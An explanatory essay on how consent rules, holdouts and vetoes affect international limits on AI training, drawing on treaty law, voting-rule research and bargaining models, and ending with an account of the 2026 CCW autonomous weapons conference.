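# Holdouts and vetoes when limits on AI need broad consent

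## What it means to require consent, and from whom

A consent rule specifies whose agreement a measure needs before a group can adopt it, before it takes effect, or before it binds a particular party. Treaties, international organisations and agreements between companies have such rules. A party that withholds consent the rule requires is a holdout, and if its refusal alone can stop the measure, it has a veto. The details of these rules matter for safety limits on artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of states and companies build the most capable systems, and a limit that one of them rejects may have little effect.

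A limit on training the most capable AI models might need consent from several parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one existing draft of such a limit, would ban training above set thresholds, low enough that some models of that year would have exceeded them. The United States and China are home to the leading developers. Taiwan is home to TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips, so any AI agreement has to deal with Taiwan's position, according to the draft's commentary. Some 190 other states would live with the results, and the companies would have to stop the training.

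Legally, two states can make a treaty between themselves without anyone else's consent, as long as they do not try to bind a third state. In practice, more states have to agree, because the limit may depend on chips or data centres controlled by a state whose consent is not legally required. Timing also matters, because consent can come up at five separate points, and a state with no power at one of them may hold a veto at another.

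### Five points at which a state can refuse

In many standing bodies, members can refuse consent before any text exists, because negotiations cannot start until the members agree to open them. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, gives the example of the Uruguay Round, a world trade negotiation launched in the 1980s. A coalition of developing countries and middle powers, the Group of Five, blocked consensus on the launch. The United States, the European Community and Japan could have called a vote, but developing countries outnumbered them and they would probably have lost. Instead, they renegotiated some of the terms to include issues the coalition insisted on.

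States negotiating a treaty must adopt its text, which fixes the wording. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules. Under Article 9, every state that takes part in drawing up the text must consent to it, unless it is adopted at an international conference. A conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

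The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which the Convention grew, explain the split. Unanimity had once been the general rule, but large conferences had used majority voting so often that the commission thought it unrealistic to insist on unanimity except for treaties between a few states. Some members wanted a conference to be able to choose its voting rule by simple majority. Others saw that a simple majority could then let itself adopt the whole treaty by simple majority, despite the opposition of a large minority. The two-thirds requirement addresses that concern.

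In a 1974 "Gentleman's Agreement", the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea chose to rule out votes on substance until all efforts at consensus had failed. Delegates therefore had to agree by a two-thirds majority that consensus was out of reach before they could vote on the text itself. The developing countries had enough votes to insist on majority voting throughout. According to Payton, they gave way because the industrialised states could refuse to take part in any agreement reached without them.

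That threat worked because a state becomes bound by a treaty in a separate step from voting on its text. A vote for the text settles only the wording. As the International Law Commission explained, it does not express the state's agreement to be bound, which takes a further act: a signature meant to have that effect, ratification (formal confirmation by the state, often after its parliament approves) or accession (joining a treaty that the state did not sign). Suppose 180 states vote on a training limit, 120 for and 60 against. The text passes with exactly two-thirds, but at that point no state has taken on any obligation under it, including the 120 that voted for it.

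Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that a third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Both articles rest on sovereign equality, the legal principle that states have equal standing whatever their size or power. No legislature sits above states, so a majority at a conference can settle the text of a treaty but cannot bind a state that declines to sign it. Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can still come to bind third states as customary law, which grows out of widespread practice that states accept as law. A numerical cap on training seems a poor candidate for this, because few states could exceed it in the first place.

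A state can consent to a treaty with exceptions, called reservations, unless the treaty forbids them or they would undermine its purpose. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the condition that all of them apply it in full, Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says a reservation needs every party's acceptance. A cap agreed between a few AI powers would probably fall under that rule, because none of them would accept the cap if a rival could exempt its largest data centre.

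Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can set its own condition for entering into force. If it sets none, all the negotiating states must consent to be bound before it takes effect, so each of them has a veto. Drafters can avoid this by requiring either a certain number of ratifications or ratification by listed states. If the treaty requires 40 ratifications, the first 40 states to ratify can go ahead and no particular state can stop them, but if it requires ratification by listed states, any of those states can block it. Before the treaty enters into force, the negotiating states may agree to apply it provisionally. A state that has signed subject to ratification must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

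Amending a treaty also requires consent, and for AI this may be the most awkward point. Under Article 40 of the United Nations convention, an amendment does not bind an existing party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its ceiling low partly because its drafters expect newer models to become more capable per unit of training. If they are right, a fixed ceiling restricts capability less each year, and somebody has to lower it. Under the default rule, a party that rejects the lower ceiling stays bound by the old one.

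### What one objector can do under each voting rule

International organisations can reduce the need for every member to consent to each decision. A state that joins the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the European Union (EU) accepts its founding treaty, including the rules for making later decisions. A majority can then bind a state that voted no, because that state agreed to the procedure when it joined. The UN Security Council is the strongest example. Nine of its fifteen members can adopt decisions that all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out, provided no permanent member votes against. A state that joins an organisation should therefore care a great deal about the voting rule, which determines how much control it gives up.

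| Rule | What a measure needs | A body that uses it | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member votes yes; in some bodies members may abstain | Council of the EU, on tax | Stop the measure by voting no |
| Consensus | No member formally objects, and nobody votes | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Stop the measure by objecting, unless the others can turn to a vote |
| Qualified majority | A set share above one half, sometimes on two counts | Council of the EU, on most other matters: 55% of members with 65% of the population | Nothing alone; it needs allies to form a blocking minority |
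| Weighted voting | Enough votes, where some members have more votes than others | IMF, which requires 85% of votes to amend its founding agreement | Depends on its weight: the United States can block an amendment alone, and no other member can |
| Tacit acceptance | A set date passes without enough objections | International Maritime Organization | Usually too little to stop the change; it must find enough other objectors in time |
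| Opt-out | The members adopt the rule by vote, and each may then exempt itself | International Whaling Commission | Exempt itself, while the rule binds the others |

The last two rules often go together, since a treaty that counts silence as acceptance may also excuse the states that do object.

Organisations use the word "consensus" for different things. In the WTO, consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so silence counts as assent. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision still counts as consensus if up to two members object (Gould 2016, *What Consensus?*). At the IMF, the chair ascertains "the sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters have enough votes to pass it in a ballot, so a small member's objection counts for about as much as its votes do.

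What happens when consensus fails matters more than how consensus is defined. Payton estimates that the UN General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Under the UN charter, though, members can always fall back on majority voting. When five states preferred to abstain openly on a resolution about the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Assembly voted, and the resolution passed with 146 in favour and none against. An objector there can force a vote but can still be outvoted. The WTO's rules also allow majority votes, but its members avoid them in practice, so an objection tends to block a decision. In a body with no fallback, consensus gives each member the same power to block as unanimity, except that a member must be willing to object openly.

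### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. About 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting, according to rounded figures in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). In Blake and Payton's statistical model, a focus on security raised the probability of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points, while a large founding membership lowered it. For an organisation outside the special categories, such as security bodies and banks, the probability was about one in two with five founders, one in four with fifteen and close to zero above forty. By these results, a treaty on AI training that was open to every state would be more likely to require unanimity because it concerned security,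 but less likely to because its membership would be very large.

The 35 percent figure needs care because Blake and Payton counted consensus as unanimity. Gould coded consensus separately in a conference draft covering 219 organisations. It was the primary rule in 27.2 percent of the organisations founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Peace and security bodies used it most, at 64 percent. Strict unanimity was the rarest rule. The two sets of shares are not directly comparable, partly because Gould allowed an organisation to be counted under both consensus and a majority rule.

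Both datasets also have to simplify. Posner writes in *Voting rules in international organizations* that the EU's rules defy simple description, and many organisations use one rule for routine business and a stricter one for whatever their members care about most. Forethought observes that the strictest rules usually cover money, security or amendments. A limit on AI training would directly affect security and would need frequent amendment. If governments modelled an AI body on those set up in recent decades, it would most likely decide by consensus. The most important part of its rules of procedure would then be whether members could vote when consensus failed.

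### Why a party refuses

Voting rules determine how much damage a refusal does. The remedy depends on the motive, and here four kinds of non-consenter need separate treatment.

A strategic holdout could accept the measure as it stands, but it knows the others need its consent and asks for something in return. The Group of Five at least behaved like one in the Uruguay Round. It blocked the launch and won changes to the terms, and the round went ahead. Such a party will respond to a side payment, meaning money, access or a concession on another matter, or if the others find a way to proceed without it.

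A sincere objector thinks the measure wrong or dangerous and would refuse even if it gained nothing by refusing. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recounts that in 1944, when Western powers claimed the larger voting weights in the new IMF, weak states feared that later policy changes would leave them exposed. Money does little to ease such a fear, but a clause allowing members to leave does more, and a reservation or a redrafted article may too. A sincere objector to a training cap might be a state that expects the cap to shut it out of the technology for good. A fixed date for reviewing the cap would at least address that complaint.

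A spoiler wants the measure to fail, so neither payment nor redrafting works on it. Spoilers often show themselves early, in arguments about procedure. According to legal scholarship that Gould cites, the states that proposed consensus at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention did so because they believed it would let them veto controls on emissions. Supporters of controls saw this and pushed for majority rule. The useful responses to a spoiler are to change the voting rule, move to a different forum, or make a treaty among willing states.

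Free riders stay outside an agreement without blocking it, and benefit from the safety that other states' restraint brings. They may also take in the business those states turn away. For example, a country with cheap electricity and no AI developers of its own could host training runs that a treaty had driven out of neighbouring countries. Because the treaty can exist without that country's signature, changing the voting rule would not solve this problem. Members can instead make staying out less attractive, for instance by forming a club, which gives its members a benefit that it denies or limits to outsiders.

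Negotiators can find it hard to tell these parties apart. A strategic holdout has an incentive to sound sincere, and a spoiler may keep requesting amendments because doing so looks like bargaining. Granting requests is a fair test, since a party that responds each time by objecting to a new article probably never wanted the treaty. Even this test can mislead, because one ministry in a government may want a better deal while another wants no deal.

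### Companies, pledges and statutes

Like a treaty, a voluntary pledge binds only those that sign it. Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest level of capability, might pledge not to train beyond some level of capability without agreed safeguards. A developer that didn't sign would have no obligation under the pledge, and those that did would often be held to it by little more than their reputation. A statute, by contrast, does not need the consent of the companies it regulates. The legislature passes it by its own majority, and it applies to every company within its scope, including those that lobbied against it.

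A country's laws can cover the companies that operate or sell there, but a developer elsewhere answers first to another government, which the country's legislature cannot overrule. For an international training limit to work, each government would therefore have to agree to it and then impose it on companies, even if those companies had never agreed.

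## Why a consent requirement gives holdouts bargaining power

Suppose ten states are considering a joint safety measure. Nine would gain 12 each, the tenth would lose 8, and the states can pay one another in the same unit. The group's net gain would be 100, which is the nine states' combined gain of 108 minus the tenth state's loss of 8.

Under unanimity the tenth state has to agree. Its outside option, what it can expect without an agreement, is zero, so it will refuse any side payment below 8. The other nine can pay up to 108 in total before they would rather drop the measure. Any payment between 8 and 108 leaves all ten states at least as well off as no deal, so the amount within that range depends on bargaining. If they split the surplus equally, the nine pay 2 each, the tenth receives 18, and every state ends up 10 ahead. A more stubborn tenth state might get much more.

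Under a seven-of-ten rule, the nine supporters pass the measure, pay the tenth state nothing and leave it 8 worse off. The measure and everyone's interests are the same as before, so the tenth state received the payment of 18 only because the earlier rule required its consent.

The nine supporters have the same power under unanimity, because any of them could withhold its vote and ask for a share of what the others gain. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote in 1962, in a chapter now on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, that each voter under unanimity "has a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)". Under the seven-of-ten rule, two supporters could drop out and the measure would still pass, so the others could ignore a supporter that asked for money.

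Another of their chapters, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives an example from town planning. In some towns, 20 per cent of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules by protesting. An owner who refuses reasonable compensation may fail to find enough allies and get nothing. If the town needed every owner's consent, the same owner could hold out for the whole value of the change.

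A party can also try to strengthen its position by committing in advance to reject any offer below a set amount. Suppose the tenth state's parliament resolves to accept nothing less than a net gain of 60, and one of the other nine does the same. Together they claim 120 of a surplus of 100, and the deal collapses although all ten states could have gained from it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, found that with such commitments, unanimity always allows an inefficient outcome that no party can improve by changing course alone. Efficient outcomes are possible only if the commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough.

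### What a majority can do to the state it outvotes

Now suppose the nine states gain 1 each and the tenth loses 20. The measure makes the group 11 worse off, yet it passes by nine votes to one under the seven-of-ten rule. Under unanimity it fails, because the tenth state would need at least 20 in compensation and the nine could offer no more than 9. The same veto that let one state demand a large payment for agreeing to a beneficial measure also lets it block a harmful one.

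Buchanan and Tullock treated the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others make against its wishes. They fall as the rule requires more members to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and the value of the deals that never happen. They rise with the number who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, where members can no longer replace someone who asks too much. A member choosing a rule in advance would pick the share of votes that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

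Whoever chooses the rule for the ten states therefore has to guess which kind of measure will come up more often. Buchanan and Tullock also point out in *The Rule of Unanimity* that when a group keeps the status quo because it fails to act together, it leaves in place a harm it could have removed.

Their answer depends on the subject. They expected members to insist on a rule close to unanimity, and to put up with slow decisions, where a decision could take away something a member already holds, such as property. States may see their security similarly, which would fit Blake and Payton's finding that security organisations tend towards unanimity. A cap on AI training could idle data centres that countries have already paid for, so the countries that own them have the most reason to demand a veto.

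Deep differences between members make the problem worse. Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining to near-unanimity would take too much time and effort in a sharply divided community, but that its members would fear one another too much to accept a lower threshold. They concluded that such a community should decide fewer things collectively, which is of limited use if the danger crosses borders.

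### Why agreement gets harder as the group grows

The United Nations has 193 members. If each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a measure, independently of the others, all of them would agree about 14 per cent of the time. Ten states would all agree about 90 per cent of the time. For 193 states to have the same 90 per cent chance, each would have to be about 99.95 per cent likely to agree.

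Governments' decisions are correlated because governments follow allies and press the last few refusers, and many share the same reasons for agreeing or refusing. If all 193 always made the same choice, the chance of full agreement would be 99 per cent. The veto itself makes full agreement less likely, since a government that would have agreed under majority rule may refuse under unanimity to get something in return for its consent.

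Buchanan and Tullock expected rational parties to reach an efficient agreement eventually, whatever the size of the group, and regarded the bargaining along the way as waste. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), however, in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, modeled a group deciding whether to approve a measure when approval requires every member's consent and only each member knows its own gain or loss. They proved that if those values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group approves an efficient measure goes to zero as the group grows. They also constructed a case in which the probability of approval goes to zero even though everyone knows that approval would be efficient.

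Suppose a measure costs 4 per state to carry out, and each state has an even chance of gaining 12 or gaining 1. The average gain is 6.5, so in a large group the measure is almost certainly worth having. But a state that gains 12 can pretend to gain 1 and refuse to pay more than that. In a group of two, this lie is risky because it might well defeat the measure. Among 193 states, one lie hardly changes the outcome and saves the liar a lot of money. If all the high-gaining states reason this way, the group can collect only about 1 of the 4 it needs from each state.

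*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) sets out the other conditions the result depends on: members contribute voluntarily, their payments have to cover the cost without outside money, and the group cannot exclude anyone from the benefits. If the group could exclude a member that offered too little, members that understated their gains would again risk losing the benefits, which is one argument for forming a club. Majority rule may also solve the problem, but in a very large group it does so by taking an extreme amount from the minority.

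The result also assumes that a veto permanently blocks the measure. In Grüner's *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, if negotiations fail, a majority vote decides the matter, with costs split equally. There may then be an efficient agreement that every member would accept. A right to vote when consensus fails, like the one in the UN General Assembly, can therefore change what a holdout can demand, even if nobody uses it.

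Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, worked out more exactly when large groups fail. They studied groups that succeed if enough members each give something up to contribute. As the group grows, success becomes almost certain if the number of contributors required grows more slowly than the group's size to the two-thirds power, and impossible if it grows faster. So when a group becomes eight times as large, the number required has to grow less than fourfold. If every member must contribute, that number grows eightfold, which is too fast for large groups to succeed.

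A simple organisation can slow the decline by asking who is willing to contribute, cancelling the project if too few volunteer, and otherwise picking as many volunteers as it needs. Battaglini and Palfrey found that such an organisation could still be effective with thousands of members. Governments also tend to know more about each other's interests than the members in these models do. The results for large groups therefore matter much less for an AI treaty among five states than for one that needs 193 signatures.

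### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

The seven-of-ten rule worked in the opening example because the outvoted state obeyed. Inside a country, courts and police can usually make a minority comply. Most international organisations have no equivalent, so *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) examines which voting rule is best if states obey a decision only when it serves their interests to do so.

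In the main model, a joint action works only if every member carries it out. The members face a long series of decisions without knowing in advance which ones they will dislike. Suppose there are again ten states, and that each supporter of a measure gains 3 while each opponent loses 7. With seven supporters, total gains and losses are both 21. Seven is therefore the smallest number of supporters at which the measure does no net harm, and seven-of-ten would be the best rule if there were a reliable enforcer.

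Without an enforcer, each outvoted state can save 7 by ignoring the vote. It will comply only if it would lose more than 7 when the other members stopped cooperating in response. If each later decision is worth 0.5 to a member on average, a state that values each decision at 95 per cent of the one before it values all later decisions together at 9.5 and complies, while a state that values each at 90 per cent values them together at 4.5 and ignores the vote. Economists call this percentage the discount factor. It is lower for governments that are impatient or expect to lose office soon, and in organisations that rarely make decisions.

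Maggi and Morelli proved that there is a critical discount factor above which states can sustain the best majority rule. Below it, unanimity is the best rule they will keep to, because no state ever has to act against its own interests. A stricter majority, such as nine of ten, does not work as a compromise, because states are outvoted less often but an outvoted state still saves 7 by defecting. Side payments to the minority make majority rule easier to sustain, but it still fails if states discount the future heavily enough. For a middle range of discount factors, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes matters and majority voting for the rest.

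A limit on AI training would be about as high-stakes as any international decision. If a government believed that a lead in AI would leave it little need for other states' cooperation, the threat of losing that cooperation would not restrain it much. In that case, a majority vote to lower a training cap might pass and then fail in practice. The model also assumes that states cannot tell which side of future decisions they will be on, which fits AI less well. The United States and China already know that a training cap would bind them more than almost anyone else. A state that expects to be outvoted repeatedly has even less reason to obey.

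### Barrett's participation game

Most treaties let states stay out, which makes free riding the main difficulty. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) models a process in which states first decide whether to join, the members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and finally each outsider decides for itself.

His model can be applied to ten identical states. A state loses 3.5 by restraining itself, and each state that does so brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including those that don't. No state restrains itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1.

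| States taking part | Net gain to each participant | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) |

The stable coalition has four members. If one of them left, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would gain nothing. A fifth state has no reason to join, because its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5. The ten states gain 26 in total with four participants, but would gain 65 if all ten took part.

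In Barrett's model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. The ratio here is 3.5, so four states join. The model implies that treaties attract wide membership most easily when there is little to gain from them. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, even though full participation would be worth 8.5 to each state.

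An entry-into-force threshold, the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone, seems to remedy free riding. Almost all international environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). A threshold also addresses a government's doubts about whether others will cooperate, which *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes as a frequent obstacle to joint action. If the ten states set their threshold at ten, any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect. Each state gets 6.5 if it joins and nothing if it refuses, so it no longer gains by free riding.

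But the other nine states may not abandon the project if one refuses. Abandoning it would get them nothing, while signing a new treaty among themselves would gain them 5.5 each. A state that expects them to sign the new treaty will refuse to join the original, because it then gets 9 instead of 6.5. The threshold works only if the nine can convince that state that they would abandon the project.

If they do convince it, they have given every state a veto. If the last state refused to ratify, the others would be 58.5 worse off in total, and that state can ask for some of this in return for ratifying, as Russia could when the Kyoto climate protocol could not take effect without it. A high threshold can therefore prevent free riding while giving holdouts bargaining power. States may also bargain over the threshold itself. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that requiring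 everyone to take part would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may secure a lower threshold and then stay out.

### When one outsider can ruin the result

In Barrett's game the harm is additive, meaning that each participant reduces it a little, and nine participants achieve most of what ten would. Now suppose that each participating state still gives up 3.5 but receives 10 only if all ten take part, and otherwise receives nothing. Full participation is again worth 6.5 to each state. If one state refuses, the other nine would gain nothing by contributing, so they will stop. Their threat to stop is believable without a threshold, and no state can free ride. But every state now has a veto whatever the treaty's voting rule, because its refusal physically prevents the result.

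Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Maggi and Morelli similarly distinguish "pure" collective action, which needs every member, from "impure" collective action, which can be worthwhile with a smaller group. In an impure case, the states in favour can go ahead as a coalition of the willing.

Whether an AI risk is closer to weakest-link or additive depends on whether a single non-participant could cause most of the harm, and how likely it would be to do so. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, might give real help to someone making a dangerous pathogen. A single release anywhere could be enough, so this risk is close to weakest-link. AI-enabled fraud is closer to additive, since each country that imposes safeguards removes some of it.

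Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk a year of losing control of a system that could do worldwide damage. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 18 per cent. If nine stop, it falls to 2 per cent. The damage would be worldwide in either case, but each developer that stops lowers the risk by nearly the same amount, so an agreement among nine would be well worth having. It would be worth much less if the tenth were almost certain to lose control, or if it took over the work the others gave up. People who disagree about whether an AI treaty can start without China or the United States may be disagreeing about these probabilities.

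Even for a weakest-link risk, a limit needs consent only from parties able to cause the harm. A state with no advanced chips and no way to get them cannot undermine a limit on very large training runs, so the number of states that must consent may be far below the 193 members of the UN. That number would rise if dangerous training became cheaper, and fall if other countries found good defences against whatever a state outside the agreement might build.

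### Why heavier penalties can keep states out

A treaty needs members to join and comply, but penalties that improve compliance can make joining less attractive. In the earlier coalition of four, each member nets 0.5. A member that secretly ignored the limit would save 3.5 but lose the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 2.5. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time and never accuse a compliant member, any penalty above 5 deters cheating.

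Suppose, however, that the inspectors wrongly penalise an honest member 5 per cent of the time. Cheating then raises a member's chance of being penalised by only 45 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed about 5.6 to deter it. At a penalty of 10, an honest member expects to lose 0.5 to mistakes, which cancels its gain from joining. The penalty therefore has to be between about 5.6 and 10. With a 10 per cent error rate, no penalty works, because deterring cheats takes a penalty above 6.25 and anything above 5 makes membership a loss. Better inspection lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating and raises the penalty that honest members can accept. Inspectors of AI data centres may find it hard to avoid errors if lawful computing work looks much like a forbidden training run from outside.

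*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes other weaknesses of large penalties. A member can escape them by withdrawing with proper notice, which ends its obligations. Punishment also tends to hurt the states that impose it, so a threat of severe punishment may not be believable.

Barrett nevertheless thinks that joining is the harder problem. The worst a member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a punishment big enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. But his 1997 model assumes that everyone can observe what each state does. A government planning a hidden training run would be counting on not being observed, and deterring it depends on how often inspectors find such runs.

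Members can also make staying out less attractive, for instance with trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty or in the economist William Nordhaus's climate model. A state that would lose more by staying out will accept stricter enforcement as a member. Barrett would reserve such penalties for free riders, because some outsiders have no interest in what the treaty protects, and forcing them to contribute may be unfair.

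## The 2026 autonomous weapons talks and treaties made outside them

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one state can block a decision. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. Protocol IV, for example, prohibits lasers designed to blind people. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers, and 111 had joined by May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Those 111 include the United States, Russia and China.

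A state that dislikes a proposed CCW protocol can stay out of it. It can also stop the other parties from adopting it, because they decide by consensus and do not vote when consensus fails. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

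The parties decided in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a document without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), required the group to work and adopt its report by consensus.

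Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 42 states were willing in September 2025 to start negotiations on the basis of the group's draft, and more than 70 were a year later. The draft still got weaker, because the group works by consensus and a single state can block agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions before the group adopted its report in September 2026. The final version lost its references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability and explainability.

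The group agreed on some substantive elements, which call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and ways to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. However, according to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. The elements do not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

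### What governments wanted from the November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what would follow the group's expiring mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the seven states left the specific prohibitions for the negotiators to work out. A slower proposal, for a draft protocol by 2028, attracted much wider support. By midweek, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, and Reuters put the number at about 100. If at least 86 of them were CCW parties, they would have had the two-thirds majority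 that is the default for treaty conferences.

The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper dated 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It saw no demonstrated need for new legal limits and thought autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if used properly. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

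Russia went further, objecting also to procedure and, by Løvold's account, to negotiations of any kind. Peru was on the other side, having joined more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states in 2023 in calling for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

Britain, France and Germany had earlier taken positions between these. In 2022 France and Germany, with five other European states, proposed banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Britain considered existing law sufficient, and in 2023 it joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles based on that law. The three never formed a single bloc on the need for a treaty, but none voted with Russia and the United States against the General Assembly's call for negotiations in October 2026.

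### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The first dispute was over observers' right to speak. In the week before the conference, two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda because Russia wanted to confine observer organisations to a single slot at the end of the day. Under its proposal, the whole slot would have to stop if any party complained that an observer had been "politicised". According to Løvold, the target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany, Britain and the United States also objected, so the United States was not acting with Russia on everything.

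Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on its opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the conference met largely in private. They were still able to adopt a decision at the end because no party objected to it.

The fullest account of the drafting is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that advocates a treaty. The account gives this sequence:

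| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
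| Friday night | Produce a protocol; in later versions, an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Other evidence supports the beginning and end of this sequence better than the middle. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but he did not name them. Farge reported for Reuters (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026) that delegates spent hours overnight on a few words and that Russia's opposition weakened the result. The official final document contains no mandate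 to "negotiate" and does not record who objected.

*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times covering Friday, describes a leaked draft containing the phrase "progressively develop further rules", which also appears in Løvold's account. Reuters understood the draft to put off binding rules, whereas Løvold describes a "framework protocol", which would normally bind the states that joined it. They may have seen different versions. Only Løvold reports the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions", and relies on others' reports in attributing that objection to Russia. The article blames both Russia and the United States in its headline but describes only Russian objections in its account of the last hours.

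The majority could also have vetoed the final text. But the expert group's mandate was running out, so a failed conference would have ended the talks. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer told Reuters on the last day. Ending the talks would have hurt the states that wanted rules but done Russia little harm, so the majority kept making concessions.

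Russia asked for more after each concession, as a country trying to prevent agreement would, yet it accepted the final text. Perhaps it preferred two more years of talks to a collapse that might have led the majority to negotiate elsewhere. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the expert group's Dutch chair had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty.

### What the conference decided and left open

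Under the new mandate, the expert group is to produce, by consensus, an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States proposed, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028, the deadline the majority proposed.

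The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. The group is to recommend a legal form in its report, including whether to adopt the instrument as a protocol. Since the group adopts its report by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation, and either could also block a protocol when the parties meet. The mandate also leaves open whether humanitarian law needs new rules. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with restrictions, so prohibitions may return to the text even though the mandate does not mention them.

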